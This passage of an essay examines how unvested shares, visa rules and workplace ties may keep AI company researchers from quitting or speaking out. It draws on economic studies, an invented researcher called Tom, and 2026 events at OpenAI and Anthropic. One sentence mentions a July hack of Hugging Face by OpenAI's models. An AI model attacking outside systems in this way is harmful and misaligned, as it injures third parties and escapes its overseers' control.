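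The effects of a small bias can add up over time. In Saccardo and Serra-Garcia's experiment, advisers responded about a fifth less strongly to unwelcome evidence than to welcome evidence, which hardly matters for a single piece of evidence. But suppose a researcher starts out thinking it 50% likely that her employer is reckless. Over several years she hears twenty pieces of bad news, each of which should double the odds, and twenty pieces of good news, each of which should halve them. She should end up back at 50%, but if she responds to each as the advisers did, she ends up at about 26%. Nobody has shown that the bias accumulates so mechanically, and she would never notice a moment at which she went wrong. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals are often unaware of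 how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

Over several years, a researcher also has chances to correct a mistaken judgment that the advisers in the laboratory did not have. The advisers saw one draw and got no feedback. A researcher can talk to people who have left, read what outside critics write, and see whether the company keeps its promises. If she is paying attention, a run of broken promises should eventually affect her judgment, even if she gives each one too little weight.

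An AI researcher deciding whether to quit also has more reason than the participants to take the question seriously. In most versions of the 15-cent experiments, only one adviser in ten was matched with a real client, and a bad recommendation cost that client an average of 20 cents at most. Participants could easily treat that as a game. A researcher who thinks her work might contribute to a catastrophe is less likely to dismiss the question, and may look harder at evidence she would rather not see.

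Much larger sums could distort judgment either more or less. Bénabou and Tirole's theory predicts more distortion when people have more to lose from the truth. When Saccardo and Serra-Garcia varied the commission and charged advisers 5 cents to see it first, 13% paid if the commission was 1 cent, 41% if it was 15 cents and 44% if it was 30 cents. Advisers in the first group had little reason to pay, since the fee was five times what they could earn. Doubling the commission from 15 to 30 cents made little difference. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia suggest that as the money grows, some advisers feel less torn and simply take it. If so, a multimillion-dollar grant would mostly produce researchers who know that they are staying for the money, which is pressure rather than bias. However, a 15-cent difference is very weak evidence about the effect of millions of dollars.

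Saccardo and Serra-Garcia tested larger stakes by raising all the payments tenfold for 275 advisers and a hundredfold for another 110, and the effect of the order did not change significantly. They also cite work by Enke and colleagues, who found that cognitive biases tend to persist across incentives of different sizes. But the hundredfold increase only raised the commission to $15, and Tom's unvested shares are worth 500,000 times that.

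Field evidence involves larger sums than laboratory experiments but is harder to interpret. Babcock and Loewenstein also reviewed a field study of negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which found the same self-serving judgments of fairness. Both sides had salaries and budgets at stake, but they also had tactical reasons to overstate what they thought was fair. The mortgage managers who bought houses at the peak of the American housing bubble are better evidence of sincere belief, though they were not randomly assigned to their jobs.

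Professional training doesn't seem to protect people either. Carnegie Mellon University describes research in which doctors and financial planners showed motivated bias about conflict-of-interest rules for their own field. The idea came from a hospital where staff objected to a new policy of this kind, and the researchers wondered whether the objections would sound as ridiculous if the policy appeared to concern another profession. AI researchers can try a similar test on themselves by imagining that the incident worrying them had happened at a rival company and asking what they would have said about it.

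## Studies of shares, staff turnover and silence in other companies

Economists have studied whether employees paid partly in shares stay longer, keep quiet about misconduct or think better of their company. But a company that grants a lot of shares may also be growing quickly or treating its staff well, which would keep people there anyway. The more convincing studies therefore use events that changed what employees stood to lose but had little to do with whether they wanted to quit, such as a vesting date or a new accounting rule.

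### Do shares keep people in their jobs?

In *The Option to Quit* (2018), Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep measured turnover at individual workplaces of companies that made large grants of stock options to ordinary employees. They compared the change in turnover at companies that made a grant with the change at companies that didn't. The sample covers companies listed in the United States from 1994 to 2005, according to Chen's *Employee Stock Options* (2025), a review for a Swedish government agency.

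In the year of the option grant and each of the two years after it, about two fewer employees in every hundred left than usual. At a company that normally loses 20% of its staff a year, and where half the staff hold options, that would cut departures among the holders by a fifth. In the fourth year, when the options had probably vested, about five more employees in every hundred left than usual, which reversed 87% of the three-year fall.

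The fall in turnover appeared only when the stock market had done well since the grant. This is evidence that the options caused it, because after a bad market they are worth little and an employee who quits gives up little. A rising market also tends to bring more job offers, which should increase turnover. But the workplace data don't show who held options or why anyone left, and a company whose shares are rising may be promoting people faster, which could also keep them from leaving. The working-paper version of *The Option To Quit* adds that the effect was larger at market leaders, a description that would fit the frontier AI companies.

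Gong, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options*, used records of individual employees at Chinese companies listed in the United States between 1999 and 2014, according to Chen. They found that shortly after a vesting date, option owners quit at a rate 88% to 239% higher than if the date had made no difference. If 1% of option owners normally quit in a month, 1.9% to 3.4% would quit in a month shortly after vesting. The researchers estimate that the options delayed departures by three to five months.

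A bonus or contract renewal due on the vesting date could produce a similar jump in departures. Gong and colleagues reduce that risk by using vesting dates whose timing was close to random. They also found the jump only among people who left voluntarily, and it was bigger among those whose options were worth more.

The largest effect was among chief executives. *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2018) examines an American accounting rule, FAS 123-R, that made companies count the value of options as an expense. To avoid some of that expense, 723 firms suddenly removed the vesting periods on existing options, which let chief executives keep 33% more options when they left. The share of these chief executives who left voluntarily then rose from 5% to 21%.

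The rule took effect at different times for different companies, depending on when their financial years ended, so a general rise in executive departures is unlikely to explain the result. But the companies chose to drop vesting, and a board that expected its chief executive to leave may have been more willing to drop it. In a 2015 draft, Jochem and colleagues put the extra equity at $1.5 million per chief executive. Tom, the invented researcher in the earlier example, has $7.5 million in unvested shares, but he is probably much less wealthy than a chief executive and further from retirement, so he could respond more or less strongly.

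The same rule led companies to give fewer options to ordinary employees. Azim, Bova and Li found in *The Impact of FAS 123R on Employee Retention* that turnover then rose more in American cities where employers had less power to enforce non-compete agreements, which are promises not to join a rival. It also rose more in research-heavy states whose courts did not protect trade secrets by stopping people from moving to a competitor. The figures cover whole cities, including many workers who never had options, so other local events could explain part of the difference. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, refuses to enforce almost all non-compete agreements. If Azim and colleagues are right, shares should matter more for keeping staff there than in most places.

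Employers seem to use stock options to keep staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *On the Use of Option Grants as a Retention Tool* (2020), by Erik Lie and Tingting Que, reports that companies cut option grants when state courts made it harder for staff to take trade secrets to a rival. When Florida, Michigan and Texas reversed such rulings, companies there raised their grants again. The cuts were larger at companies that spent heavily on research, and cuts for ordinary staff were larger where rivals were nearby. Lie and Que didn't measure whether fewer people left, so this is evidence about what employers believe.

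Most of the people in these studies were probably leaving for another job, where the new employer could make up for the shares they lost. Shares should therefore give a researcher a stronger reason to stay if she would be leaving for a charity or a university. But a researcher who thinks her work is dangerous has a reason to quit that most job-changers lack, and she may be less willing to wait.

The studies of ordinary staff suggest that shares mostly postpone departures, though new grants every year may postpone them indefinitely. Aldatmaz and colleagues acknowledge that repeated grants probably led them to underestimate the later rise in departures. Even a delay of three to five months could matter at an AI company, which may train and release a new model in that time.

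### Staying and staying silent

None of these studies recorded whether the people who stayed complained. An employee can stay and object, or resign and say nothing, and shares give each choice a different financial cost. The invented researcher from the first section has 30,000 vested and 18,000 unvested shares at $100 each. Suppose a public warning from her would cut the share price by 10%.

| | She says nothing | She warns the public |
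|---|---|---|
| She stays | No loss | $480,000 if she keeps her job; $2.1 million if the company dismisses her |
| She resigns | $1.8 million | $2.1 million |

A 10% fall is a high estimate, because one researcher's criticism rarely moves the value of a large company. With a 1% fall, speaking out would cost her $48,000 if she kept her job. Most of the financial risk of speaking out as an employee therefore comes from being fired, which would cost her the unvested shares. Those shares give her a reason to stay and to keep quiet while she works there.

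Resigning would cost her $1.8 million, and going public as well would add only $300,000. A colleague whose shares have all vested would lose little by leaving, so the fall in the share price may be the larger part of his financial risk.

### Options at companies that falsified their accounts

*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines whether managers at companies that misstated their accounts used stock options to discourage whistleblowing. False accounts usually hold up the share price, so an employee who reports the fraud reduces the value of her own options.

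Call and colleagues studied 663 firms that faced lawsuits over misreporting between 1996 and 2011. The firms granted 14% more options during the periods of alleged misreporting, according to Fortune (2017). The researchers compared the firms' grants with those of similar companies and with the firms' own grants in other years. Among the misreporting firms, those that gave ordinary employees more options were more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations.

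Sloan (2016), in the journal's published discussion of the article, called this evidence "largely circumstantial". One alternative explanation is that options are a cheap way to pay staff when the shares are overvalued, and executives who have inflated the share price know that it is too high. Chen cites work by Bergman and Jenter, who found that companies grant more options when executives think the shares are overvalued, as judged by how much stock the executives are selling. Granting options across a workforce is also an expensive way to buy silence, because most employees know nothing about the accounts.

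The link between bigger option grants and fewer whistleblowers could also have another cause. The companies that granted more options might happen to have had frauds that fewer employees knew about. The sample includes only companies that eventually faced lawsuits, so it misses any company where options kept staff quiet enough that a fraud never came out. If there were such companies, the study understates the effect.

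In *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019) found that companies did more to manage their reported profits when ordinary employees received more of their pay in options. The companies did this more through business decisions, such as postponing spending, than through accounting entries. The link was weaker where outsiders monitored the company closely, and neither overvalued shares nor a shortage of cash explained it. These results make it more plausible that options change how ordinary staff behave, although helping to meet a profit target is very different from covering up a fraud.

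Shares could also give employees a reason to speak. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* presents the argument that people who want long-term wealth from their shares should want to stop a fraud before it gets out of control. Chen cites as support a study by Adwan and colleagues of 985 listed companies in Europe, in which companies with more employee ownership tended to have better financial reporting. Whether shares encourage silence may therefore depend on how soon the employee expects to sell. A researcher who plans to hold her shares for ten years has a financial reason to prevent an accident that would ruin her company, but not to prevent harm to other people that wouldn't affect the share price.

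### Who exposes fraud, and what it costs them

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) traced who exposed each reported fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In their 2007 version, employees exposed 19% of the cases, industry regulators 16%, and auditors and the media 14% each. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that polices the stock market, exposed 6%. A later count gave employees 17% of 216 cases, more than any other group, according to Whistleblowers Blog.

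Employees exposed more frauds than anyone else, but not many given how much better placed they are to notice them. Among the whistleblowers whose names became public, 82% said that their employer had fired them, pushed them out or changed their responsibilities. Dey's *How Costly is Whistleblowing?* also reports substantial financial losses, which were worst for ordinary employees. The study covered people who used the False Claims Act, an American law against defrauding the government that lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Whistleblowers under the act could expect to receive about $140,000.

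Dyck and colleagues used the act to examine the effect of rewards. The American government pays for a large part of health care, so a fraud by a health care company is often a fraud against the government, and an employee who reports it can claim a reward. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those in other industries. The reward may explain only part of this gap, because false bills also leave a paper trail that many clerks and nurses can see, and the sample included few health care cases.

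In the 2007 version, Dyck and colleagues found no increase in frivolous suits, although critics worry that rewards encourage baseless accusations. Rewards may also deter fraud. Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* describes research by Heemin Lee on companies subject to state versions of the act, which suggests that such laws help deter it.

Dyck and colleagues did not measure whether the employees who kept quiet owned shares, so their work can't confirm Call and colleagues' account. It does make the account more believable, because if employees speak up more when the law pays them to, they may well speak up less when it costs them money. But a $140,000 reward would cover only about 7% of the $2.1 million that the invented researcher would lose if the company dismissed her for a public warning.

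### Optimism inside Google

Google ran internal prediction markets that give direct evidence of employees' beliefs. Employees used play money, with a chance of winning prizes, to trade contracts on questions such as whether a product would launch on time. If a contract is worth 100 points when an event happens, a price of 60 means that traders think the event is about 60% likely. If events priced at 60 happen only half the time, the traders have been too confident.

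In *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (2008), Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz analysed about two and a half years of this trading and found that employees were too optimistic. The bias was significantly stronger on days when Google's shares were rising, and new hires were among the optimists. Employees who sat within a few feet of each other tended to make similar trades.

A rising share price can be good news about the company, so some extra confidence on those days would be reasonable. But if good news were the whole explanation, the optimistic forecasts should also have come true more often, and the bias should not have grown. Something other than evidence was affecting the traders' judgment, though not necessarily their own shares. Employees with no shares might also feel cheerful when everyone around them is celebrating, and the result doesn't separate that mood from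 a financial stake. A better test would compare employees who held a lot of stock with otherwise similar colleagues who held little.

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) extended the work to Ford and Koch Industries. The abstract of an earlier version, published in 2010, reports that the markets beat the forecasts of company experts, reducing the average squared error by up to 25%. The most notable flaw was the optimism at Google, but flaws of this kind generally shrank as unskilled traders dropped out and experienced ones bet against them. Those traders soon found out whether a product had launched on time, whereas an AI researcher who is too confident about her company's safety work may wait years to find out, and nobody makes money by betting against her.

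The Google results concern business questions, and a researcher could overestimate next year's revenue while judging the company's safety record accurately. The two judgments are probably connected, though, since an employee who thinks the company is well run will tend to assume that its safety testing is too.

People who accept pay in shares may have been optimists before they joined. Chen describes an experiment by Hales and colleagues in which participants chose between a fixed wage and pay linked to a share price, with the same expected value. The more optimistic participants preferred the share-based pay, even after the experimenters allowed for differences in appetite for risk. So if a one-time survey found that AI researchers with large share grants trusted their employers more, it couldn't show whether the grants had increased their trust, trusting people had accepted more of their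 pay in shares, or both.

### From fraud to AI safety

An accountant who finds false invoices knows that the company is breaking the law, and a court can later check whether she was right. A researcher who thinks her company released a model too early is usually complaining about something legal, and the harm she fears may never happen. So an accountant who stays silent to protect her stock options probably knows she is hiding fraud, while a researcher who does the same may have persuaded herself that there is nothing to report.

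An employee who reports lawful conduct also has much less to gain. The False Claims Act pays a reward only if the government recovers money, and a rushed safety test usually involves no offence and no money to recover. Legislators have proposed protections for whistleblowers at AI companies, but protection against dismissal would not in itself pay them anything.

The researcher is freer than the accountant in some respects. She can argue for more testing in a meeting, or publish research on the model's weaknesses, without accusing a colleague of a crime. A warning about future harm is also less likely than proof of fraud to lower the share price, so her vested shares give her less reason to hide it. Call and colleagues' result therefore probably overstates how strongly vested shares would silence AI researchers. It applies better to cases where the company has broken a law or a public commitment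 and only a few insiders know.

Dyck and colleagues could count who spoke up because the frauds in their sample eventually became public. No comparable list of reckless decisions at AI companies exists, and experts disagree about which decisions would belong on it. Without such a list, nobody can calculate how many researchers saw a serious problem and kept quiet, or how many did so because of their shares.

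## Studies of visas and workplace friendships

A visa might keep even a researcher with no shares to lose from quitting freely. Suppose Tom, who has $7.5 million in unvested shares, comes from India and works in California on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers. A company obtains an H-1B for one person to do one job. If Tom resigns, he loses his unvested shares and, unless he acts quickly, his right to stay in the country.

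### What a visa holder must do after resigning

American rules allow Tom to stay for up to 60 days after his job ends, or until his authorised stay runs out if that comes sooner. According to The National Law Review, this grace period covers people who quit as well as those who lose their jobs. It also covers holders of the O-1, a visa for people of "extraordinary ability" that suits researchers with a strong publication record. Workers get one grace period for each approved stay, it doesn't itself allow them to work, and officials can shorten or refuse it, according to Shen (2026) in *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce.

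Tom can stay beyond the 60 days if he or a new employer files the right papers within that time. The National Law Review lists four such filings: he can apply for a different immigration status, for permanent residence (a green card), or for a work permit on the ground of "compelling circumstances", or a new employer can file a petition for him.

An H-1B holder can generally start a new job as soon as the government receives the new employer's petition, according to Mondaq's *DHS Proposes Eliminating 60-Day Grace Period For Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*. The new employer can file while the researcher still works for the old one, so a researcher with a firm offer may never need the 60-day grace period. Starting early carries some risk, because the researcher would have to stop work if officials later rejected the petition. An O-1 holder has to wait for approval before starting.

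A pending green card complicates quitting. The employer usually has to show that it can't find a suitable American worker, then file a petition for the researcher, who then applies for the card. If the researcher resigns during the first stage, a new employer has to start over. Once officials have approved the petition, the researcher normally keeps their place in the queue, though a new sponsor must still file its own petition. If the researcher's own application has been pending for 180 days, they can move to a similar job without losing the application. A job campaigning against the former employer probably wouldn't count as similar.

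The green card queue can last more than a decade for people born in India, because American law caps the share of cards that go to people born in any one country. Some researchers can shorten their dependence on an employer by petitioning for themselves, based on their achievements or the national importance of their work. They still have to wait in the queue, but their place in it no longer depends on the employer.

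### Proposed changes to the rules

In September 2026 the Department of Homeland Security proposed to abolish the 60-day grace period. The public could comment until 10 November, according to NoticeWatch's *Eliminating the Discretionary 60-Day Grace Period* (2026). El Cronista's *Foreign workers who lose their jobs in the U.S* reported after that date that the government had not issued a final rule.

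Under the proposal, Tom and any family members who depend on his visa would lose their status the day after his job ended. The government could begin removing them at once (de Guzman, 2026, *Trump Administration Proposes Cutting Grace Period for H-1B and Other Visas*). The change may affect people who resign as well as those who lose their jobs (Mondaq, *DHS Proposes Eliminating The 60-Day Grace Period For Foreign Workers*).

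The government argues that a worker's status should depend on the job that justified it, and that the current rule creates too much paperwork. Shen replies that the grace period lets employers recruit people the immigration system has already vetted, an argument that serves the interests of the Chamber's members.

Someone who plans to resign could adapt by having the next employer file first, but someone dismissed without warning could not. The change would therefore increase the risk of staying and criticising the company more than the difficulty of a well-planned exit.

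In September 2025 President Trump also proclaimed a $100,000 payment for certain new H-1B petitions, mainly for workers outside the United States. He extended it in September 2026 for another year, but the government isn't collecting it. A federal court in Massachusetts struck down the agencies' implementation in June 2026, and another in California blocked it on 30 September, according to The National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee*. The government has appealed both decisions. Officials have begun approving petitions without the payment, according to Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump's $100,000 fee*. Business Today's *H 1B $100,000 fee update US approves petitions without payment* reports that they say they will collect it if the court orders are lifted.

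The $100,000 H-1B fee would matter little to Tom if he changed jobs without leaving the country. It could matter a great deal if the grace period were abolished, because a new employer might then have to hire him from abroad. A separate proposal for a $103,265 fee would also apply to first-time applicants already in the country, such as foreign students, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle*. Google could pay either fee much more easily than a small charity could.

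In Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, employers sponsor many foreign staff on Skilled Worker visas. When one of them resigns, the employer must tell the Home Office, which usually cuts the visa short and gives the worker 60 days to find another sponsor or leave. Unlike an H-1B holder, the worker normally has to wait for a new visa decision before starting the next job. Researchers with a Global Talent visa can change employers or work for themselves, though they must show some earnings in their field when they renew.

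### Why a rival is the easiest place to go

| What Tom does next | What it involves on an H-1B |
|---|---|
| Joins a rival AI company | Its lawyers file the petition before he resigns, and he can generally start once the government receives it |
| Joins a university or large research institute | The same process, usually for much less pay |
| Joins a small charity | The same process, but the charity must find a lawyer, the fees and a job that qualifies, perhaps for the first time |
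| Looks for work | He has up to 60 days for an employer to hire him and file |
| Campaigns without pay | He has no employer to sponsor him, so he must find another status, perhaps through a spouse, or leave |

Under the visa system, Tom's easiest legal option is therefore to do the same work for a competitor. That suits a researcher whose only objection is that their employer is careless, but it makes the least sense for one who thinks nobody should be building the technology.

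Employers compete by lottery for a limited number of new H-1Bs each year, but Business Today notes that workers already counted against the limit generally don't need to enter again. This helps small charities like Tom's, which would need the money and the paperwork but wouldn't have to win the lottery.

### How often visa holders change employer

*Inter-firm Mobility and Return Migration Patterns of Skilled Guest Workers* (Depew, Norlander and Sørensen, 2017) tested a claim critics of the H-1B often make, that its holders are indentured to their employers. It used personnel records from six large Indian information technology companies operating in the United States between 2003 and 2011. The workers moved between firms a good deal, and how often they did so varied with their earnings and the state of the economy.

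In *How Restricted Is the Job Mobility of Skilled Temporary Work Visa Holders?*, Hunt and Xie (2019) used a national survey of American graduates and found that temporary visa holders changed employer voluntarily about as often as Americans with similar characteristics. But the rate of these moves jumped when visa holders received permanent residence, which suggests that some had been waiting for it. From the size of the jump, they estimated that the wait reduces mobility by about 20%, for example from ten in a hundred changing employer in a given year to eight.

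The jump in job-changing after a green card arrives resembles the one Gong and colleagues found among option owners after a vesting date, and a green card works rather like a vesting cliff. Comparing similar people before and after they get the card is more informative than comparing immigrants with Americans, because people who have already moved to another country may be unusually willing to move again. Immigrants could therefore change jobs as often as Americans even if their visas restricted them.

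Both studies mostly describe people who moved from one sponsoring employer to another. They are good evidence that Tom could join a rival, but almost none about whether he could quit to campaign or take six months off to think. An Indian software contractor in 2008 also had fewer employers competing for him than a leading AI researcher has now.

Many researchers could be in Tom's position. The best available figure comes from the *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* by MacroPolo, an American think tank, which studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of the top fifth who worked at American institutions, 37% earned their first degree in the United States and 38% earned it in China. If the place of a first degree is a fair guide to origin, roughly six in ten came from abroad. The share who depend on an employer for their visa must be lower, because many foreign-born researchers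 have since become permanent residents or citizens. The sample covers both universities and companies.

Visa risk can change a decision even when it adds little to the total cost of quitting. Tom thinks there is a 60% chance that his company is doing serious harm, which makes quitting worth $9 million to him, against a cost of $8.1 million. If he also sees a 30% chance that the charity won't file in time, and would pay $4 million to avoid having to leave the country, the cost rises by $1.2 million. His break-even point then rises from 54% to 62%, above his 60% estimate, so he stays.

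If the charity files before he resigns, most of that risk disappears and he should go. But he has to arrange the filing while still working for the company he means to leave, and he may put that off.

The visa probably biases Tom's judgment less than his shares do. His shares are worth more if this company succeeds, whereas almost any sponsor can keep him in the country. With another offer in hand, he can admit that his employer is reckless without putting his visa at risk. Someone halfway through a green card application has more reason to think well of the company. Hunt and Xie measured people's moves, not their opinions, so their results can't show whether visas bias judgment in this way.

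### Links, fit and sacrifice

Researchers who quit can lose friends at work whatever visa they hold. In *Why People Stay* (2001), Mitchell, Holtom and colleagues proposed that people stay in jobs partly because of job embeddedness, which has three parts. Links are a person's ties to other people and groups, fit is how well the job and the place suit them, and sacrifice is what they would give up by leaving. Each part covers life outside work as well as inside it, so a house near a good school counts as a sacrifice, as does a generous pension.

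"Why People Stay" (Mitchell et al., 2001) measured embeddedness among staff at a grocery chain and a hospital, then recorded who left. More embedded employees were less likely to quit, even after the study controlled for job satisfaction, commitment to the organisation, how many other jobs people thought they could get, and whether they were looking for one. Two equally satisfied employees may therefore differ in whether they leave, depending on how much holds them in the job.

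Findings differ on whether ties at work, such as friendships, predict who will quit. In *The Effects of Job Embeddedness*, Lee, Mitchell and colleagues (2004) found that only ties outside work predicted who would leave, while ties at work predicted how well people did their jobs and how much they helped their colleagues. But Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2012) later pooled 65 samples in *When and How Is Job Embeddedness Predictive of Turnover?* and found that both kinds of tie were associated with lower turnover.

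None of these studies assigned friendships at random. Someone who already plans to leave may stop making friends at work, which would produce the same pattern.

An AI researcher could score highly on all three parts of the measure. Their partner or housemates may work at the same company, which makes work and personal life hard to separate. Only a few companies can train the largest models, so a specialist in that work fits almost nowhere else. Quitting would also mean giving up shares and perhaps a visa. But because the measure combines money and friendships, a high score doesn't show which of them keeps the researcher there.

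Friends can also affect what Tom believes. He may know the woman who runs the safety tests and trust her judgment. That gives him reasonable grounds to trust the tests, but much less reason to trust the release date, which she may not control. He may also be reluctant to reach a conclusion that seems to condemn people he likes. Moore and colleagues suspected that this kind of loyalty biases judgment more than pay does, but their test couldn't settle the question.

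### When colleagues leave

Friendships can make departures spread. *Turnover Contagion* (Felps, Mitchell and colleagues, 2009) studied 45 branches of a regional bank and 1,038 departments of a national hospitality company. Employees were more likely to quit when their co-workers were less embedded in their jobs and were looking for other work, whatever their own attachment to the company. Felps and colleagues argue that people who see co-workers looking for other jobs start to think about leaving and to regard it as normal.

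Some of this may not be contagion. If a branch gets a bad manager, everyone there may start job-hunting at once. The researchers controlled for other features of the individuals and groups, but couldn't rule out every shared cause. The same problem arises at AI companies, where a serious incident might lead several members of a team to quit without influencing one another.

If resignations are contagious, a small change in one person's willingness to leave can have large effects, as Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) explains. For example, in a group of ten researchers, the first might resign whatever the others do, the second if one other has, the third if two have, and so on. Once the first resigns, all ten eventually leave. But if the second needs to see two resignations instead of one, nobody follows the first, even though only the second researcher has changed.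 An outsider who saw that single resignation would learn little about how close the others had come to leaving.

Colleagues may also follow a departing researcher because they think she knows something they don't. That is sensible if she worked on the project that worried her. It is less sensible if five people resign in turn and each treats the earlier resignations as independent evidence, when all five are relying on the first person's judgment.

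### The staff letter at OpenAI

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to resign and follow him to Microsoft unless the board brought him back and stepped down. Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them, which made it much easier to leave. Altman returned the same week.

Some employees felt pressured to sign. One told Business Insider that long-serving staff with the most money at stake had drafted the letter and called colleagues late on a Sunday night to urge them to sign (*OpenAI employees really, really did not want to go work for Microsoft*, 2023). This account comes from a single anonymous employee. But in a company of 770, the few who hadn't signed would have been easy to notice, even if nobody had called them.

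Staff also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from them at a valuation of about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Loyalty to Altman, fear for the company, pressure from friends and the wish to sell shares were all reasons to sign, so the number of signatures can't show how much each contributed. It also doesn't show how many people would really have left. The article reported that many staff had no wish to work at Microsoft, and those who signed never had to carry out the threat.

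### The group chats of September 2026

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of recklessness, his former colleagues discussed it in a group chat. *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*, a New York Times report by Isaac and Conger, quotes one as writing that Coxon had said "what we've all been saying". Another wrote that it was good he had taken "the group chat public". Researchers at several companies also discussed organising at private dinners and in encrypted chats, according to a fuller version of the report in The Irish Times.

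So at least some colleagues already agreed with him that the technology was extremely dangerous, but they became more willing to say so. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that two senior Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly supported some of his claims while keeping their jobs. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Employees at OpenAI and Google DeepMind made public warnings of their own in the same week. These reports describe speech spreading from person to person rather than a run of resignations.

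Ghaffary (2026), in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, mentions that several safety staff had left major AI companies in the preceding months. But they left before Coxon did, so he can't have caused their departures. The July hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models had alarmed many people at once and may explain much of the response.

Some people who stay warn publicly about the dangers, which is evidence against a simple form of denial in which money or friendship stops staff from seeing any danger. Marks wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. This differs from what we would expect under Bénabou's model, in which bosses' denial spreads to their staff, but Marks was giving his impression, not survey results. He was also describing fear of the technology, which staff can share while still overrating their own company.

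In a thread reproduced in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, Coxon says that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but think nobody else will act responsibly, so they must build the technology themselves. This belief could lead them to overrate the company. If the belief is true, it is a strong reason to stay. But it is also very comfortable for a group of friends with valuable shares, and anyone who rejects it implies that the others should leave too. Employees who sat near each other also made similar trades in Google's prediction markets, but that doesn't show whether they were sharing a mistake or good information.

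### Staying together

Colleagues can also make it easier to object without leaving. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff began as an informal project to help employees hold their companies to safety commitments, according to The Irish Times. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it two days after Coxon's resignation. She acknowledged that readers might be wondering whether to leave, and urged those who stayed to ask how to use their leverage.

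AI researchers appear to have some influence over their employers. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Staff also claim credit for moving the company towards supporting regulation in several states. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's policy depended mainly on what it was seeing in its own technology.

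If Tom's colleagues can change the company's conduct by acting together, he loses more by leaving, because the group loses a member. This lowers H in the earlier inequality and gives him a sound reason to stay. He may also use the group as an excuse to stay, going to the dinners and signing the letters while his shares vest. It would help if the members agreed on what to ask for, by what date, and what to do if the company refuses.

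In the Astral Codex Ten blog post *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, Scott Alexander argues that researchers don't need a formal union. American law protects two or more employees who act together over their working conditions, including from being fired for it. Strikes over safety in general may not be protected, and the law doesn't normally cover staff who supervise others. Alexander thinks researchers' scarcity protects them better than the law does, because a company can't easily replace a dozen of its best people.

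That protection is weaker for one person acting alone, and weaker still for a visa holder. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. Alexander believes the accusations were false and that the company was punishing people close to a leak. An American citizen who thinks her dismissal was unlawful can live on her savings while she fights it. Tom could win the same case a year later, but he would have only 60 days after his dismissal to find a new sponsor under the present rules, and no time under the proposed ones.

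## Share sales and departures at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish lists of who has left, when, or how many shares they gave up. But both companies have let staff sell shares on dates that became public, and Anthropic had to disclose a good deal about its staff's shares before it listed. If shares keep people in their jobs, departures should cluster just after vesting cliffs, tender offers and lock-up releases.

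### The sales in order

*AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) cites an estimate by the news site The Information that staff and early investors at the two companies sold about $14 billion of shares privately over five years. OpenAI held at least eight of these sales, which paid its employees more than $9 billion. Anthropic held its first in May 2025.

| Date | Company | Who could sell | Cap per person | Valuation |
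|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | OpenAI, several sales | Eligible staff | $10 million in recent years | Various |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, buyback | Current and former staff with two years' service | 20% of holdings, up to $2 million | $58 billion |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Current and former staff, after a two-year wait | $30 million | $500 billion |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Current and former staff | Unclear | $350 billion |
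| June 2026 (planned) | OpenAI | Staff | Unclear | $730 billion |
| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic, stock-market listing | Current and former staff other than the founders | 10% of holdings on the first day | About $1.5 trillion |
| After the 2026 annual results | Anthropic, second selling window | The same people | Another 35% of holdings | Market price |

More than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold a total of $6.6 billion in shares in October 2025, Mint reported. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, which made up about a third of the total, and the others averaged roughly $8 million each. The earlier cap of $10 million had frustrated researchers who held far more than that, but OpenAI said it tripled the cap because investors wanted to buy more. Because employees had to wait two years before selling, many who had joined after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 were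 selling for the first time.

Anthropic's April 2026 share sale reportedly fell short of its planned size because staff kept their shares. By November the company was worth about four times as much, and $1 million of shares kept in April was worth nearly $4 million at the listing price, after dilution from new shares.

Anthropic also tried to stop staff from selling shares in any other way. In May 2026 it warned that share transfers without its board's approval were void, and it named eight trading platforms, including Hiive and Forge, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026). Someone who left with $5 million in vested shares might therefore have had no lawful way to sell any of them until the listing.

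### Anthropic's rules after the listing

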